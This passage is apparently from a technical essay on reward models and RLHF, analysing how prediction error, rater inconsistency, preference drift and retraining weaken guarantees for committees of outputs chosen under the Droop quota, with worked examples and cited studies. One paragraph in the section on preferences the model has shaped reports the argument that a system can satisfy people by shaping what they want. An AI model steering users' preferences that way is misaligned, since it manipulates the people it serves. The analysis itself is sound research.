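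They also show how to remove "outliers", reward models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, without losing much calibration. This is meant to keep out extreme views, but it can also remove an ordinary minority. Suppose 90% of raters have one ranking and 10% have the reverse. The majority's model disagrees with a random rater 10% of the time, and the minority's model 90% of the time. If the developer removes every model that disagrees more than five times as often as the best one, the limit is 50%, so the minority's model is removed. The remaining ensemble has an average squared error of only 0.01. On a committee of ten, the 10% minority would have been large enough to earn a seat under the Droop quota.

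Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a warning sign that is easier to obtain. Their method gives each output a range of scores instead of one number, then measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between outputs. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Differences between outputs explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. A low figure suggests that a single score would hide a disagreement. It doesn't show whether the people who dislike one output are the same people who like another, because the method treats each output's range separately.

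### How wrong can the predictions be?

If the developer knows which comparisons came from the same person, they can try to predict each rater's preferences with a model. The committee rule then takes one predicted ballot per rater, and we can work out how far the guarantees still hold despite the prediction errors.

Take a committee S and an outside candidate c. Every rater who really prefers c to all the members either appears as an objector in the predictions or is someone the model got wrong. If the model is wrong about this for at most a share ε of raters, whichever outsider we choose, then

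$$\delta(S) \le \hat\delta(S) + \varepsilon$$

where δ(S) is the true objecting share and δ̂(S) is the predicted one. To prove that a committee is locally stable, the predicted share plus ε must not exceed the Droop threshold of 1/(k+1).

| Seats | Droop threshold | Highest predicted share allowed if ε = 5% | Highest predicted share allowed if ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% |
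| 5 | 16.7% | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.1% | No proof possible |
| 20 | 4.8% | No proof possible | No proof possible |

With ten seats and 100 raters, a group of ten is enough for a quota. A reward model could predict the other 90 raters correctly and miss the objections of those ten. It would be 90% accurate but predict no objections, so the group would lose all its protection.

Published reward-model accuracies are well below 90%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that reward models without information about the user predict individual preferences correctly 70–75% of the time. A judge given the user's criteria reaches about 98–99%, so a large part of what the models miss is specific to the user.

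In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, with only one reply in each pair drawing on personal memories. The best model predicted 72.8% of their clear preferences, against an average of 58.8% for ready-made reward models. If a model misjudged objections as often as the best model misjudged these single comparisons, ε would be about 27%, and the bound would give no guarantee for committees of three or more seats.

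The bound describes the worst case, in which every error hides an objector. Random errors would partly cancel out, but real errors are often biased in one direction. In the same study, the automatic judges were much more likely than the users to favour the replies that used memories. If a developer picks a committee for its low predicted objecting share, the model has probably missed some objections to it. The developer should therefore estimate ε for the chosen committee, using raters who played no part in choosing it.

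Errors can also concentrate in particular groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with people who judge whether online content is offensive. In most of its tests, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When a model's profile came from the same dataset as the human judgements, the pattern varied by model.

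Two other studies found that reward models behave differently depending on who a question is about or who appears to be asking it. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model tended to score an identical response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a reward model on a social bias benchmark and found that the model's accuracy ranged from 33% to 55% depending on the nationality in the question. Neither result measures errors about raters from those groups, but both give reason to report ε separately for each group.

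A developer can use a simple test to check whether predicted ballots are individual. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tests whether a model fitted to a user predicts that user's comparisons better than a model fitted to another user chosen at random. If both do equally well, the developer has repeatedly predicted the average person's ballot rather than each voter's own.

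### Raters who change their minds

The same bound applies when a rater's old ballot stands in for their current opinion. If at most a share ε of raters have changed their minds about whether they prefer an outsider to the committee, the current objecting share is at most the old share plus ε. Errors from different sources add up. With three seats, if the predicted objecting share is 6%, the model error is 10% and another 10% of raters have changed their minds, the current objecting share could be as high as 26%, just above the Droop threshold.

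*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons after three days. They chose the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% for replies they had called much better and 59% for those they had called slightly better. The sample is tiny, but it suggests the model's 72.8% may be better than it looks. If each answer reflects a fixed preference with an occasional random slip, 74% agreement means people slip about 15% of the time. Even a perfect model of their fixed preferences would then match only about 85% of their answers.

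Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) have much more data, but on kidney allocation. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, they asked 404 people in three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. For the people whose answers and apparent reasoning shifted most, AI models predicting their answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable people. These errors usually grew with time since training. A developer who used such predictions as votes would therefore represent people who are still making up their minds less reliably.

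Random errors affect the two kinds of guarantee differently. For local stability, they tend to make a small objection look larger. Suppose 5 out of 100 raters really object and 10% of answers flip at random. On average, 4.5 real objectors and 9.5 other raters will appear to object, for a total of 14. With ten seats, 14 objectors look like a violation, although the real 5 are not one. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the true 5% by calculating (14 − 10)/(100 − 20), but only if the error rate is the same for every rater.

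For PSC, wrong comparisons make real groups look smaller, because a single one can remove a rater from a solid coalition. In the 55-30-15 example, Group B has a claim to b1 because all 30 of its raters put b1 first, and the reward model must get five comparisons per rater right to show this. If 5% of comparisons are wrong, only about 23 of the 30 will still appear to put b1 first, below the Droop quota of 26. The joint claim of Groups B and C for b1, b2 and c1 requires nine correct comparisons per rater, and about 28 of the 45 raters will still appear to support it, just above the quota.

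Removing inconsistent raters can bias the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points out of 100 on average, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a filter might not remove any one community, but it would still remove people who tend to be more permissive. Repeating some questions and averaging each person's answers would keep these raters in the electorate.

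People sometimes seem to change their minds when only the context has changed. Haghtalab and colleagues allow for this by counting each combination of person and task separately. A committee chosen for one kind of prompt may therefore not suit the same people on another. The model that writes the replies also matters, so a developer cannot treat "a reply that uses what it knows about me" as the same candidate across models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memories to those without by 48% to 37%, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the replies without memories by 60% to 31%.

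### Preferences that the model has shaped

The outputs people see can also change their preferences. In the 55-30-15 example, 45 raters prefer b1 to every member of {a1, a2, a3}. Suppose the developer offers only those three replies for a year, and 20 of the 45 get used to them and come to prefer a1 to b1. That leaves 25 objectors, one short of the Droop quota, so the committee becomes locally stable with the same three replies.

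Whether this is a problem depends on why the raters' preferences changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes changes caused by adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice. Raters who tried the secular replies and found them more helpful have learned something, while others may have given up on getting what they wanted. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences can succeed by shaping what they want. The objecting share has the same weakness, since it counts both kinds of rater as satisfied.

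*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. All of them either risk encouraging unwanted influence or make the system too cautious, so developers probably have no formula for choosing between a rater's ballot from last year and the same rater's ballot from today. Keeping the original ballots and also polling people who haven't used the system would at least show how far users' opinions have moved.

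### New outputs after further training

Even with fixed preferences, a committee is stable only against a particular list of candidates, and each round of training changes the list. In the 55-30-15 example, {a1, a2, b1} is locally stable. Suppose the retrained model writes a new reply, d, that Groups B and C rank first and Group A ranks just below a3. The 45 raters in Groups B and C prefer d to every member of the committee, which is enough for an objection at either quota. Replacing b1 with d gives {a1, a2, d}, which nobody objects to. The Gehrlein-stable committee {a1, a2, a3} doesn't change, because each of its members beats d by 55 to 45. In this example, the new reply helps the minority only if the developer selects the committee again.

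Training can also make a minority's favourite disappear from the list. Dong and colleagues describe training as a series of rounds that each multiply a response's probability by e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets the strength of the update, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. In profile P, output a scores about 0.54 higher than c. If β is 1, the scores stay the same, and the model wrote both outputs equally often at the start, ten rounds make a more than 200 times as likely as c. A developer who then samples 20 outputs as candidates for a committee will probably not see c.

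More rounds of training don't necessarily bring the reward model closer to the raters. Dong and colleagues prove that the embedding error and the frequency of cycles can each rise or fall from one round to the next, depending on which responses training makes more common. The process settles only when the reward model scores all the remaining responses equally and so no longer ranks them.

A developer can't test a committee against everything a model might write, but can test it against a random sample. Suppose the developer draws 60 new outputs and asks raters about each one, and none attracts a quota of objectors. If more than 5% of the model's outputs would attract a quota, the chance of finding none in 60 draws would be less than 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the current model writes something that defeats the committee at most 5% of the time, at least among these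 raters. The developer needs a new sample after the next round of training.
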